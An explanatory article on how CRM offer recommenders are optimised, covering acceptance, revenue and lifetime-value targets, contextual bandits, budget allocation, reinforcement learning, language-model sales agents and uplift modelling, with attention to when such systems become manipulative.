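# Machine-Learned Product Offers in Customer Relationship Management: How They Are Optimised and When They Become Manipulative

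## What is an offer recommender, and what is it told to maximise?

Customer relationship management (CRM) is the set of records, software and practices a company uses to manage its dealings with each customer. A bank's CRM system holds accounts, phone calls and complaints, while a phone company's holds each customer's handset, contract and contract end date. Companies keep such records on millions of people, and many now let software use them to decide what to try to sell to each person. An offer recommender is software that chooses which product, plan or discount to propose to a given customer. For example, a bank's recommender might offer one customer a credit card, another a mortgage, and a third, who looks likely to leave, a year without fees.

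Most of these systems learn from past offers and customers' answers to them. Some keep learning as they run, using methods called contextual bandits, which try an offer, observe only that offer's result and adjust. Either way, the company picks a number to maximise, often the chance that the customer says yes. Much of the time this is harmless, because people mostly say yes to things they want. But they also say yes by mistake, under pressure, or because they are short of money that week, and those answers go into the training data too. This is why people worry about manipulation, which roughly means influencing people by exploiting their weaknesses instead of appealing to their reasons.

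### The customer profile

The customer profile is the set of recorded and inferred facts about a customer that the system takes as input. Its core is a record of what the customer bought and paid, which web pages they opened, and when and why they last called. It usually also includes their age, address and household.

A supermarket's recommender can draw on much more data. According to The Markup's *Forget Milk and Eggs* (2023), the American chain Kroger adds details of each purchase to a shopper's history whenever the shopper uses a loyalty membership at the till. Bluetooth beacons in its stores may also detect a phone with the Kroger app, record the visit and send personalised offers. ConsumerAffairs' *Kroger uses 'income predictor' to shape pricing, investigation finds* reports that the loyalty programme covers more than 95% of purchases.

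Other entries, such as Kroger's "income predictor", are guesses. *Kroger's Surveillance Pricing Harms Consumers and Raises Prices*, by the privacy group EPIC, gives the hypothetical example of a grocer labelling someone who buys organic food and visits gym websites "interested in fitness and not price sensitive". Such guesses can be badly wrong. For *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports looked at Kroger's file on Hazem Salem, a man in Oregon, and found almost everything in it wrong. According to NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports look at the real prices of store loyalty programs*, Kroger replied that demographic data can help it filter audiences for coupons, but that it does not rely on demographic data from outside suppliers and so does not correct that data.

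The resulting offer can appear almost anywhere the company deals with the customer. A training guide from Pega (2026), an American seller of CRM software, lists the web, mobile apps, email, chatbots and the contact centre, where a human agent passes the offer on. Offers are especially important when a customer is trying to leave, whether by phone or on a cancellation page. Pega's *Prioritizing actions based on customer relevance and business priority* gives the example of a customer who calls to cancel a mobile package because of poor service. The company can set the software to add 100% to the weight of retention offers when it detects that the customer intends to cancel.

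### Offers, films and advertisements

Choosing an offer for an existing customer resembles recommending films or goods from a catalogue and showing advertisements to strangers, but it differs from both. A streaming service has thousands of titles, its subscribers have already paid, and a bad suggestion wastes an evening at worst. An advertiser knows little about the viewer and mostly hopes for a click or a first purchase. A company making an offer to an existing customer has few offers to choose from and a long history with that person. It often proposes a contract, and the new product may replace one the customer already pays for.

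If a shopper takes the large coffee instead of the small one, the shop gains only the difference between the two margins (margin is roughly what remains of the price after direct costs). If the shopper adds a cake, the shop gains the cake's whole margin. A system that only predicts what people will buy next does not make this distinction. *StoBasket* (2026) quantified the resulting loss with data from five markets. Even after its suggestions were re-ranked by margin, a published recommender for shopping baskets missed 11% to 52% of the attainable extra margin on offers.

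Software sellers also separate the two jobs. Amazon Web Services' recommendation service, Personalize, has one set of methods for choosing a user's next best action and another for finding groups of users to target in marketing campaigns. But the jobs can overlap. Pega's software can send its choices to paid space on Google, Facebook and Instagram, so a known customer may see a personal offer as an ordinary advertisement.

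The trade calls this choice the "next best offer". IIA's *The Rise Of Next Best Offers*, a post from a research firm in business analytics, describes such offers as targeted offers of things that customers are likely to be particularly interested in and to buy. Singhal, Shroff and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Online 'Next Best Offers' using Deep Learning*, emphasise the company's side, describing the next best offer as an extension of the recommender system that keeps "business objectives in focus". Their system returned nine in ten of its offers within 38 milliseconds, fast enough to make an offer while a customer is still on the page.

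"Next best action" is a broader term that also covers service messages, reminders, hardship notices and, in Pega's account, doing nothing when no offer is relevant enough. It can apply outside selling too. In *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making*, Cao and Zhu (2021) define the next best action as the one with the highest reward given the client's state and history, and they tested their method on debt collection by an Australian government agency. Someone has to specify the reward before any action can be called best, and in this case the debt collectors did.

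### The possible targets

The reward is the number the system is built to maximise, and the policy is the rule that maps a customer profile to an offer. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a sale and 0 for a refusal, so the best offer is the one with the highest acceptance probability (vendors call this "propensity"), the estimated chance that this customer will accept it. Amazon Web Services' *Next-Best-Action recipe* defines the next best action as the one that users "will most likely take". It learns from records marked "taken" or "not taken" and needs at least 50 of each to score an action, though a record that a customer only viewed the action can count as a refusal. By default, it predicts behaviour over the next 14 days. If the company has entered a value for each action, the more valuable of two equally likely actions ranks higher.

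A recommender can also be told to maximise revenue. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) worked with a large American home-decor retailer that emails its customers a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off. Their standard rule picks the discount v that makes (1 − v) × q(x, v) largest, where q(x, v) is the chance that a customer in situation x buys at that discount. If a customer had a 5% chance of buying at 10% off and a 5.2% chance at 20% off, the rule would pick 10% off, because 0.90 × 5 is 4.5 and 0.80 × 5.2 is about 4.2. A system that maximised acceptance would choose 20% off for nearly everyone, since in 99.5% of past cases the model predicted that a larger discount would make a purchase more likely. In a randomised test on more than 20 million customers in 2024, the revenue rule, which considered only the next day's sales, brought in 4.5% more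 per user than the retailer's older method.

Commercial packages usually combine several aims. Pega's guide uses an invented bank customer, Miranda, and scores each possible action by multiplying three numbers: the probability that she accepts, the value to the bank if she does, and a "lever" that managers can adjust to promote whatever they currently want to sell. A premium checking account scores 2.7% × $492 × 1.10, or $14.61, while downloading the bank's app scores 18.5% × $20 × 1.25, or $4.63. The account therefore ranks above the app, although Miranda is nearly seven times as likely to take the app. By acceptance probability alone, the account would rank ninth among her eleven actions, but the formula raises it to third. First place goes to a waiver of her annual fee, which she has a 44% chance of accepting. The lever can also decide which offers come first. In Pega's *Action arbitration*,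 two checking accounts with low acceptance probabilities reach the top because the bank wants to promote them. Adobe's *Create ranking formulas* similarly lets a company choose its own mix of acceptance score, offer value and context.

In the Pega example, the software considers Miranda's own interest only before scoring, when it applies "suitability" rules that people at the bank have written. Miranda cannot keep up her monthly payments, so one of these rules removes a rewards card from the list although she is eligible for it. The scores for the remaining actions do not measure how accepting them would affect her. Her protection therefore depends on how many such rules the bank writes and how good they are.

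Another target is retention, where the reward is 1 if the person is still a customer at some later date. The most ambitious target is lifetime value, the profit a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship. It includes the profit from a sale today and the sale's effect on later profit.

Who gets a coupon can depend on whether the recommender maximises immediate reward or lifetime value. Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, studied this with 68 weeks of records from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where they work. They sorted riders into eight groups by how recently and how often they had ridden in the past 28 days, and how much money those rides brought in. Each week the system could give a rider a discount or nothing. One policy maximised that week's reward, a blend of business measures. The other maximised the sum of all future weekly rewards,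 with each week counting 10% less than the one before. A reward ten weeks away therefore counted for about a third of one today.

Both policies had the same coupon budget, and they differed most in how much they spent on two groups of riders. The short-sighted policy favoured riders who had recently gone dormant, because coupons have the largest immediate effect on them, prompting trips they would not otherwise have taken. The far-sighted policy favoured new riders, in whom a few early trips can start a habit. Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate that the far-sighted policy yields 8% more lifetime value than the short-sighted one, and 19% more than Lyft's historical pattern of coupons. These estimates come from a model of rider behaviour fitted to past data, and no live experiment has yet confirmed them.

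A longer horizon removes some bad incentives. A company that maximises lifetime value has a reason not to sell customers something that will drive them away next month. But lifetime value still measures the company's profit, so a subscriber who stays for years because cancelling is a nuisance has a very high lifetime value.

### What a training record looks like

The best-known public example of the data behind such systems comes from a Portuguese retail bank that sold term deposits by telephone. A term deposit locks up money for a fixed period in return for interest. The version in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) has 45,211 records, each with 16 inputs and a label showing whether the client subscribed. Here are two of those records as they appear in copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The first is from *banking marketing* and the second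 is from *uci bank*.

| Field | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 20 |
| Job | management | student |
| Marital status | married | single |
| Education | tertiary | secondary |
| Credit in default | no | no |
| Average yearly balance | €2,143 | €502 |
| Housing loan | yes | no |
| Personal loan | no | no |
| Type of telephone | unknown | mobile |
| Date of last call | 5 May | 30 April |
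| Length of last call | 261 seconds | 261 seconds |
| Calls in this campaign | 1 | 1 |
| Contacts before this campaign | 0 | 0 |
| **Subscribed** | **no** | **yes** |

(The table combines day and month in one row and omits two fields about earlier campaigns, which contain no information for either client.) The table includes the length of the call, but a model that uses it cannot help decide whom to call, because nobody knows how long a call will last before making it.

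Moro, Cortez and Rita (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing*, left it out. Their dataset, which was larger than the public one, covered 52,944 phone contacts from May 2008 to June 2013, of which 6,557 (12.38%) ended in a subscription. The bank made some of these calls; in others, the client had rung about something else and the agent brought up the deposit. They kept 22 of 150 candidate inputs and compared four kinds of model on the last year of calls, retraining every ten contacts. A small neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.80, which means it gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher score than a randomly chosen refuser about 80% of the time. The bank was ringing all its clients at the time, but it could have reached 79% of the buyers by ringing only the better-scoring half.

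The engineering is now outdated, but records of this form are still used. The label is final when the call ends, and the data don't include whether the client later needed the money or had understood that it would be locked up.

One input, the gap between the best rate the bank offered and the national average, does bear on whether the deposit was a good deal for the client. Moro and colleagues used it to predict whether the client would subscribe. A better rate raised the predicted chance of a subscription until the gap reached about 0.7 percentage points, but made little difference beyond that. They concluded that a rate slightly above the competition's seems to be enough. A bank that maximises acceptance therefore has little reason to pay more, even though the client would earn more from a higher rate.

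A company can record that a customer accepted an offer immediately and at almost no cost. To record whether accepting it benefited the customer, the company would have to find out months later what the product was worth to that person and compare this with what they would have done otherwise. Almost no training records include this information. How far, then, does maximising acceptances differ from maximising the benefit to customers?

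## How does the system decide which offer each customer gets?

When a customer opens an app or rings a call centre, the software turns the customer's profile into numbers, estimates how likely they are to accept each offer, drops the offers that the company's rules forbid, and picks one of the rest. It then records whether the customer accepts and uses the result to improve later estimates.

### From profile to acceptance probability

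A statistical model can use a customer's profile only as a list of numbers, which engineers call a feature vector. Some facts can go into the list directly, such as an age of 58 or a balance of €2,143. Categories must be converted to numbers, usually by giving each category its own place in the list, with a 1 if it applies to the customer and a 0 if it doesn't. For example, the manager in the Portuguese bank's records gets a 1 under "management" and a 0 under "student".

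The system has to condense each customer's history into counts and averages. For the home-decor retailer's coupons, Baek and colleagues reduced each customer's shopping, browsing and email history to 61 numbers, or features, such as how many emails the customer had clicked in the past 28 days and the best coupon they had received in the past week. Because some features become outdated within hours, Singhal and colleagues kept every customer's features in memory and updated them after each action on the site.

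The next step is to estimate an acceptance probability for each offer. In the simplest arrangement, the company trains one model per offer, using past customers who received that offer. The oldest method still in wide use is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Logistic regression converts a score of 0 to a probability of 50%, a score of −2 to about 12%, and a score of −3 to about 5%. Training finds the weights that make the recorded answers most likely. The weights are easy to interpret, but each feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. If a roaming package appeals to young customers only when they travel, logistic regression misses this unless an engineer adds the combination as a feature by hand.

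Boosted trees find such combinations automatically. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the customer under 30? did they use their phone abroad last month?) with a number at the end of each branch. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, a popular version, comes up throughout this field.

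Separate models work badly when there are many offers, because each model learns only from the customers who received its offer. The alternative is a single model that takes numbers describing both the customer and the offer. Such a model can estimate the response to two free months partly from the responses to one and three. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) uses 200,000 records from a real email campaign that asked customers to extend their service contracts. Each record has 113 features about the customer and 17 about the offer, such as the percentage discount, the number of free months and the size of any credit. The offer features combine into 50 different offers. The paper counts an offer as a success if the customer extends within three days.

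Baek and colleagues also used a single model, but they split it in two because they mainly wanted to know how a customer's behaviour changes with the discount. For a customer with features x and a discount v, the score is

s = α(x) + (v − 0.15) × β(x)

Here α(x), estimated with boosted trees, describes how likely the customer is to buy at 15% off. β(x), estimated with a form of logistic regression, describes how much a larger or smaller discount changes that likelihood. So two customers with the same chance of buying at 15% off can still get different coupons. The most responsive customers had recently clicked on emails, put things in their carts or used a lot of coupons. Customers who had just received a good coupon responded less to another one.

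### Picking one offer

If the company wants to maximise margin, the system picks the offer a with the largest p(a | x) × m(a), where p(a | x) is the chance that a customer with features x accepts a, and m(a) is the company's margin if they do.

Suppose a newspaper can propose three things to a particular reader:

| Offer | Acceptance probability | Margin | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly plan | 0.12 | €60 | €7.20 |
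| Annual plan | 0.05 | €110 | €5.50 |
| Trial | 0.25 | €20 | €5.00 |

A system that maximises acceptance offers this reader the trial, while one that maximises margin offers the monthly plan, even though similar readers decline it seven times in eight. The monthly plan's score would still be €7.20 if this reader opened the paper only twice a month.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities can also change which offer ranks first. The annual and monthly plans would rank equally if the annual plan's acceptance probability were about 6.5%, so a model that estimates 5% when the true probability is 7% picks the wrong plan. This can happen even with a good AUC, because a model can rank readers perfectly for the annual plan while setting all its probabilities too low. To compare different offers, the company needs calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 5% of customers with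 an estimated probability of 5% accept.

A more accurate model can bring in less revenue. The literature review in *Optimizing B2B Product Offers with Machine Learning, Mixed Logit, and Nonlinear Programming* (Colias, Park and Horn, 2023) describes a 2018 comparison in which boosted trees and a simpler model from economics each chose which products to display. The simpler model predicted purchases less accurately on test data but brought in significantly more revenue per visit. One plausible reason is that most of a model's accuracy comes from identifying who buys a lot, which helps little in deciding what to show them.

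Rules then narrow the choice of offers. Some are obvious, like not offering a subscription to a subscriber. Others limit how often the company contacts a customer, or protect customers in difficulty, like the bank's rule that kept Miranda from being offered the rewards card. In principle, it doesn't matter whether the software applies these rules before or after scoring, as long as it never selects a forbidden offer.

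### Why the system has to experiment

An offer recommender collects responses only to the offers it makes. If a reader refuses the monthly plan, nobody learns whether they would have taken the trial. Most of the data therefore come from offers the system already favours, and an early mistake can become permanent. Suppose the annual plan is new and the first ten readers offered it all refuse. If its true acceptance rate is 10%, this happens about a third of the time. A system that always made the offer it estimated to be best would drop the plan and never collect the data that could correct the error.

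Contextual bandits deal with this by sometimes making an offer other than the one that looks best. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to spend money to find out which pays best. An ordinary randomised test gives each offer to a fixed share of customers until the test ends, while a bandit changes those shares as customers respond. Trying other offers can lower results at first, before the algorithm has gathered enough evidence (*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, 2026).

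The crudest method is epsilon-greedy. The system picks an offer at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one that looks best so far. With ε = 0.1 and the three newspaper offers, a random pick earns €5.90 on average, €1.30 less than the monthly plan. Since only one reader in ten gets a random pick, experimenting costs an average of 13 cents per reader. The method is easy to run and audit, but wasteful, because it keeps testing offers that have already failed thousands of times.

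Upper confidence bound methods direct the experiments at offers about which the system knows little. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and pick the highest total. In a standard version that ignores the customer's features, the total is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of offers made so far and n is how many of them were this offer. Suppose that after 1,000 proposals the monthly plan has an acceptance rate of 12% from 900 tries and the annual plan has 5% from 100. If the reward is 1 for each acceptance, the totals are about 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 and 0.05 + 0.37 = 0.42, so the annual plan goes next. Each new refusal shrinks its bonus until the monthly plan takes over again.

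Thompson sampling does something similar using random draws. For each offer it keeps a probability distribution over the possible acceptance rates, draws one value at random from each distribution, and makes the offer with the highest draw. For yes-or-no answers, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which is updated by adding acceptances to its first parameter and refusals to its second. Before any data, Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 3 acceptances and 17 refusals, it becomes Beta(4, 18). Its mean is 4/22, or about 18%, slightly above the raw rate of 15% because the starting assumption still has a small effect. Its standard deviation is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%. With 30 acceptances in 200 offers, the standard deviation would be less than a third of that.

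Suppose that offer has a margin of €35. Its expected margin is then €6.36, less than the monthly plan's €7.20, so a system that never experimented would not choose it. Thompson sampling chooses it whenever the draw exceeds about 0.206, which happens roughly 35% of the time if the monthly plan's value is already well known. If the offer really is worse, further refusals narrow the distribution, and the system rarely chooses it.

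Some companies now sell such systems as "agents", a word many readers will associate with language models. In *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025) describe the product of their company, Aampe, which uses Thompson sampling with Beta distributions. For each user, it separately picks attributes such as the timing, tone of voice, selling point and any promotional incentive, then sends the closest match from a catalogue of messages that human marketers maintain. They tested it for three weeks on 6.4 million users of a ride-hailing and food delivery app. For the three features that involved a transaction, the share of users who completed one rose by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. But the agent's push notifications were sent in addition to the standard ones that everybody got, so the test cannot separate the value of choosing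 messages well from that of sending more of them.

The Indian fantasy-sports company Dream11 tested a bandit on 6 million users in February and March 2025 and began extending it to all its users that May, according to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026). The bandit's reward combined revenue, weighted at 1.0, with engagement and retention, each weighted at 0.5.

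### When the answer comes late

All these methods need feedback soon after the offer. If the company cares about a purchase weeks later, it usually trains the system on a quicker signal, such as whether the customer opened the message that day. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), who work at the American marketplace Thumbtack, found in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* that this can lead a system to favour the wrong messages. They studied push notifications on a large consumer marketplace, where a bandit chose among about five messages and the company wanted conversions (bookings, purchases and the like) within 30 days. Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert, but the messages that produced the most same-day signals tended to produce the fewest conversions.

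Keen customers both tap on messages and buy, so taps and purchases are correlated across customers. But a teasing message may still collect taps from people who were never going to buy. In a simulation Lee and colleagues built with this structure, a policy that maximised the quick signal did 50% worse than picking messages at random. The evidence from the real system is weaker, because a correlation across five messages is very uncertain. But in a later live test, too, the one-day signal would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days.

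The live test used an upper confidence bound method and chose the message at random one time in ten. It produced no overall gain for the business. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the five messages being about equally good for the users who generate most conversions.

They also warn that a bandit's lead over random messages may not come from personalisation. In another simulation, all customers responded alike, so personalisation could not help, but a "personalised" policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it had learned which messages worked better for everyone. A company that credits such a lead to personalisation may be measuring a gain it could have achieved by sending every customer the same well-chosen message.

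### A newspaper's call centre

*Contextual Bandits for Personalized Subscription Plan Offerings in Digital Content Services* (Battista, Ieva and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system with most of these parts. The team built it with RCS, the Italian publisher of the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, to help call-centre operators decide which digital subscription to propose. RCS sells four types of subscription, each available monthly or annually and at several price levels. The system covers a representative selection of these offers.

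The system uses the person's browsing over three months, their device, their location and their subscription status at the time of the call. A separate XGBoost model for each offer estimates the probability that the person will accept it. A bandit policy then selects an offer, and the design allows for several policies, including a form of upper confidence bound. Beta distributions stabilise the early estimates for offers with little history. The company retrains the models every month and runs them every day. The operator sees up to three proposals for each person.

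The marketing team can choose among three modes, which differ in the reward:

| Mode | What the system favours |
|---|---|
| Standard | Offers that match what the call centre proposed in the past |
| Retention | Offers whose subscribers are less likely to leave within a year |
| Revenue | Offers with a higher estimated lifetime value, measured as expected revenue |

In the general design, the reward is 1 if the customer accepts the offer and 0 if they decline. In the standard mode of the call-centre version, the reward is instead 1 when the system's choice matches the operator's historical proposal, so the system learns to imitate the call centre. If operators habitually pushed one plan on everyone over 60, the system would be rewarded for choosing that plan for those customers too.

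The headline result is a top-3 accuracy between 0.85 and 0.9. In standard mode, this means that the historical proposal was among the system's three suggestions 85% to 90% of the time. It doesn't measure how many readers subscribed or whether the system increased subscriptions. High top-3 accuracy is also easier to reach when there are few offers. With eight offers, three random guesses would include the historical proposal 37.5% of the time, and always suggesting the three most common proposals might do much better. Battista and colleagues call their evaluation early, and it doesn't compare sales with and without the system.

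The other two modes are closer to what a business wants, but they rely on data from past subscribers. If readers who choose the annual plan stay longer, the plan may be the reason, or they may already have been devoted readers. Retention mode would favour the annual plan in either case.

### Sharing a budget among customers

So far each customer's offer has been independent of everyone else's. But discounts cost money, and a marketing department usually has a fixed budget, so it has to decide which customers should get the expensive offers.

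One solution is to put a price on spending. Baek and colleagues multiplied the discount in their scoring rule by a number λ, so that the system picks the discount v with the largest

(1 − λv) × q(x, v)

where q(x, v) is again the chance that the customer buys. With λ = 1 this is the revenue rule. Take a customer with a 5% chance of buying at 10% off and a 6% chance at 20% off. At λ = 1 the scores are 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the customer gets 20%. At λ = 2 they are 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the customer gets 10%. Each day an employee of the retailer starts at λ = 1, adds up the discounts that customers would probably redeem, and raises λ until the total fits the budget. This one number coordinates 20 million decisions, and the software can still treat each customer separately.

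The retailer's test also shows where the extra money came from. The system sent 12% more of the 12%-off coupons than the old method did, and revenue from those coupons tripled. Baek and colleagues conclude that the system sent small discounts to people who were going to buy anyway and kept large ones for people who needed a push. Profit rose by 5.6%, more than overall revenue did, but some shoppers presumably paid more than they would have under the old method because the system predicted they would pay it.

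Phone companies face a harder version, because they may have a limited stock of each offer. Bhunre, Sen and Sarkar (2023), in *A Greedy Approach for Offering to Telecom Subscribers*, write the expected revenue from a subscriber as

β(p − x) + (1 − β)(1 − α)p

Here p is what the subscriber pays each month, x is the value of the offer, β is the chance that the subscriber accepts it, and α is the chance that they leave otherwise. The formula assumes that someone who accepts will stay. Each subscriber can get at most one offer, and the company cannot hand out more of any offer than it has.

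Their method repeatedly gives an offer to whichever subscriber has the highest expected revenue at that point. This isn't optimal, although they present it as such. Suppose the company has one €3 credit, which either of two subscribers would accept with a probability of 0.5, and a subscriber who accepts it stays. Anna pays €50 a month and has a 2% chance of leaving. Ben pays €20 and has a 30% chance. With the credit, Anna is worth €48.00 and Ben €15.50, so the method gives it to Anna. Without it, Anna is worth €49.00 and Ben €14.00. Giving the credit to Anna therefore loses €1.00, while giving it to Ben would gain €1.50. The method should instead compare how much the offer changes each subscriber's expected revenue, which is much harder to estimate than the revenue itself.

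Real systems work within several limits at once. The framework that Ramachandiran and colleagues built at Lyft can take a cap on total spending, minimum and maximum spending on particular groups, a ceiling on how often people get each kind of offer, a shared budget for competing offers, a list of forbidden combinations, and fairness rules. The software finds the policy with the highest long-term value that satisfies all of them. It also calculates a "shadow price" for each limit, which is how much value the company would gain by loosening it slightly. A manager can use this to see what the next dollar of budget would return, or how much value the company forgoes because of a rule that protects customers. The fairness rules only require that every group of customers get at least a minimum number of offers. They prevent neglect but don't protect a group from getting too many offers, or bad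 ones.

### Sequences of offers

One offer changes how the customer reacts to the next. Someone who received 20% off on Monday may find 10% off on Tuesday insulting. A bandit algorithm doesn't account for this because it treats each offer as a separate event.

Baek and colleagues could measure this because 150,000 of the retailer's customers got random coupons for 11 days. They compared customers whose best coupon in the previous five days had been 12% or 15% with customers who had seen 17% or 20%. The first group bought 70% more often when the day's coupon was small, and 56% more often when it was large. These figures are rough, since customers bought on fewer than one day in a thousand. Other time windows gave differences from −1% to +137%, though in almost all of them the first group bought more often.

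Baek and colleagues worked out how a patient seller would schedule discounts for a customer who remembers only the best discount of the past few days. An optimal schedule repeats each worse discount until the customer has forgotten the better one before it, then offers a good discount once. With a three-day memory, the schedule could repeat the sequence 15%, 15%, 15%, 12%, 12%, 12%, 20%. The system the retailer adopted does not plan such cycles, but it still produces some variation because recent coupons are among its inputs.

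Reinforcement learning is the general method for planning sequences. It describes the customer's situation as a state, and it scores an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that follows:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here γ discounts later rewards, as in the Lyft study, and the value of a state is the score of the best action available in it. Suppose a regular rider is worth 20 to a ride-hailing company, an occasional rider is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Without a coupon, a new rider brings in 2 this week and has a 20% chance of becoming a regular rider rather than an occasional one, so the score is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. With a coupon, the rider brings in 1 but the chance rises to 50%, so the score is 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. A reinforcement learner would therefore send the coupon, while a bandit that counts only this week's money would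 not.

In Lyft's data, a coupon nearly tripled that week's expected reward among high-spending riders who had not ridden recently. For high spenders who had ridden recently but not often, it more than doubled the chance of moving into the most valuable group.

The best-known field test was in livestream shopping, where hosts present goods and viewers buy as they watch. In *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2023) trained a system on past records from a livestream platform worth billions of dollars, then tried it in a large field experiment. The system raised revenue by twice as much as policies that target each customer without regard to timing, and it had a 20% advantage over a planning method that relies on an explicit model of customer behaviour. Effective tactics included offering smaller discounts for attractive hosts' shows and increasing coupon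 values faster for low spenders.

Liu's experiment shows that planning ahead can work, but other results are less firm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Targeting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 26.75% more long-term revenue than methods without reinforcement learning, but in a simulation. The system learned to open with several promotions in a row, then add "cooldown" periods between them so that customers stopped expecting a discount. Giving too much weight to the future reduced revenue. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports four live tests of a system that plans ahead when deciding which users get incentives. With spending held equal, the system did not detectably change the company's long-term measures in any of them.

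### Language models

Most of the systems above would have looked familiar ten years ago. Language models are now entering the pipeline, though in different places.

*LCM-Promo* (2026) describes how iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company, used a fairly small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to predict how lapsed customers would respond to different promotions. The model replaced only the old predictor, which averaged past orders for each combination of customer group and promotion and so needed new experiments for every new discount. A conventional optimiser still divides the budget. In a month-long randomised test with the same optimiser and budget limit in both groups, the language model raised conversion by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6%.

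Language models can also write the messages, as in *CRMAgent* (2025), where several models work together to improve online merchants' weak marketing texts. They can set discounts too. In *AIGP*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model adjust the discount on each product at Tao Factory, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, and the value of goods sold rose by 13.21% over 14 days. The researchers withheld individual customers' profiles from the model to prevent price discrimination, so everyone sees the same discount. Their result suggests that a seller can gain substantially from better pricing without knowing who is buying.

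A bank's trial personalised offers further, with the help of AI models that imitate particular customers. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* that response rates rose, but the comparison among about 330,000 customers does not isolate the effect of the AI.

The biggest change is an agent that holds the whole conversation. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports on Javo, a sales agent that his own company makes. Javo is an open-weight language model further trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It asks website visitors what they need, recommends products, answers objections and can add items to the cart. It may offer only the discounts and terms the site allows, and a filter checks prices before the visitor sees them. On the three financial-advice sites in the trial, it could book consultations but not recommend products.

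The trial ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who chatted, Javo converted 21.6% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model given the same tools and instructions. On 20 sites with human sales staff, Javo converted 11.26% of the people it talked to, and the staff converted 11.20%. Javo's cost per conversation was 1.8% of theirs.

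Besides picking an offer, an agent like this decides what to ask, which product to praise and how to respond to a doubt. Whether customers accept shapes those decisions too. One stage of Javo's training used 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in past conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before a sign of progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. The selection of pairs did not consider whether customers who bought were later glad they had. The trial was somewhat stricter, because it subtracted refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after the trial ended, and returns and complaints stayed within limits that Tannenbaum had set in advance.

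## Does a high chance of acceptance mean that the offer made the difference?

Often it doesn't, because many people who accept an offer would have bought without it. For example, some of the people who bought after chatting with the sales agent Javo had probably arrived ready to buy. Tannenbaum could measure the agent's effect only because a random group of visitors got no agent. Most offer recommenders learn how often customers with a given profile accept an offer, without separating the sales it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

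Uplift separates the two. It is the acceptance probability with the offer minus the chance that the customer would have bought without it.

### Two outcomes, only one of which happens

Statisticians define uplift with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if a customer would buy with the offer and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same for a world without the offer. The effect of the offer on this customer is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because the company either makes the offer or doesn't. What a company can estimate is the average effect among customers with the same features x:

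τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Since each outcome is either 0 or 1, there are four types of customer:

| Type | With the offer | Without the offer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys anyway | buys | buys | 0 |
| Buys only if asked | buys | doesn't buy | +1 |
| Never buys | doesn't buy | doesn't buy | 0 |
| Put off by being asked | doesn't buy | buys | −1 |

Marketers call these four types of customer sure things, persuadables, lost causes and sleeping dogs. *Better Retention with Uplift Modelling* (2019), a paper from the consultancy Stochastic Solutions, illustrates the last type with an imaginary phone call. A mobile company offers a valued customer a free handset in return for a longer contract. The customer, who hadn't realised the old contract was over, asks to cancel immediately.

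Now take three customers:

| Customer | Chance of buying with the offer | Chance without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

A system that ranks customers by acceptance probability contacts A first. If it contacts 1,000 people like A, 600 buy, but 580 would have bought anyway. Among 1,000 people like B, only 200 buy, but the offer causes 150 of those sales. Contacting 1,000 people like C reduces sales from 140 to 100, and the company would record the 100 sales but not the 40 it lost.

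The uplift of 0.02 for people like A is the share who are persuadable, meaning they buy only if asked, minus the share whom the offer puts off buying. The figures for A fit a group in which 2% are persuadable and nobody is put off, but they fit equally well a group in which 12% are persuadable and 10% are put off. Even a perfect experiment can't tell these groups apart, because it never shows both outcomes for the same person.

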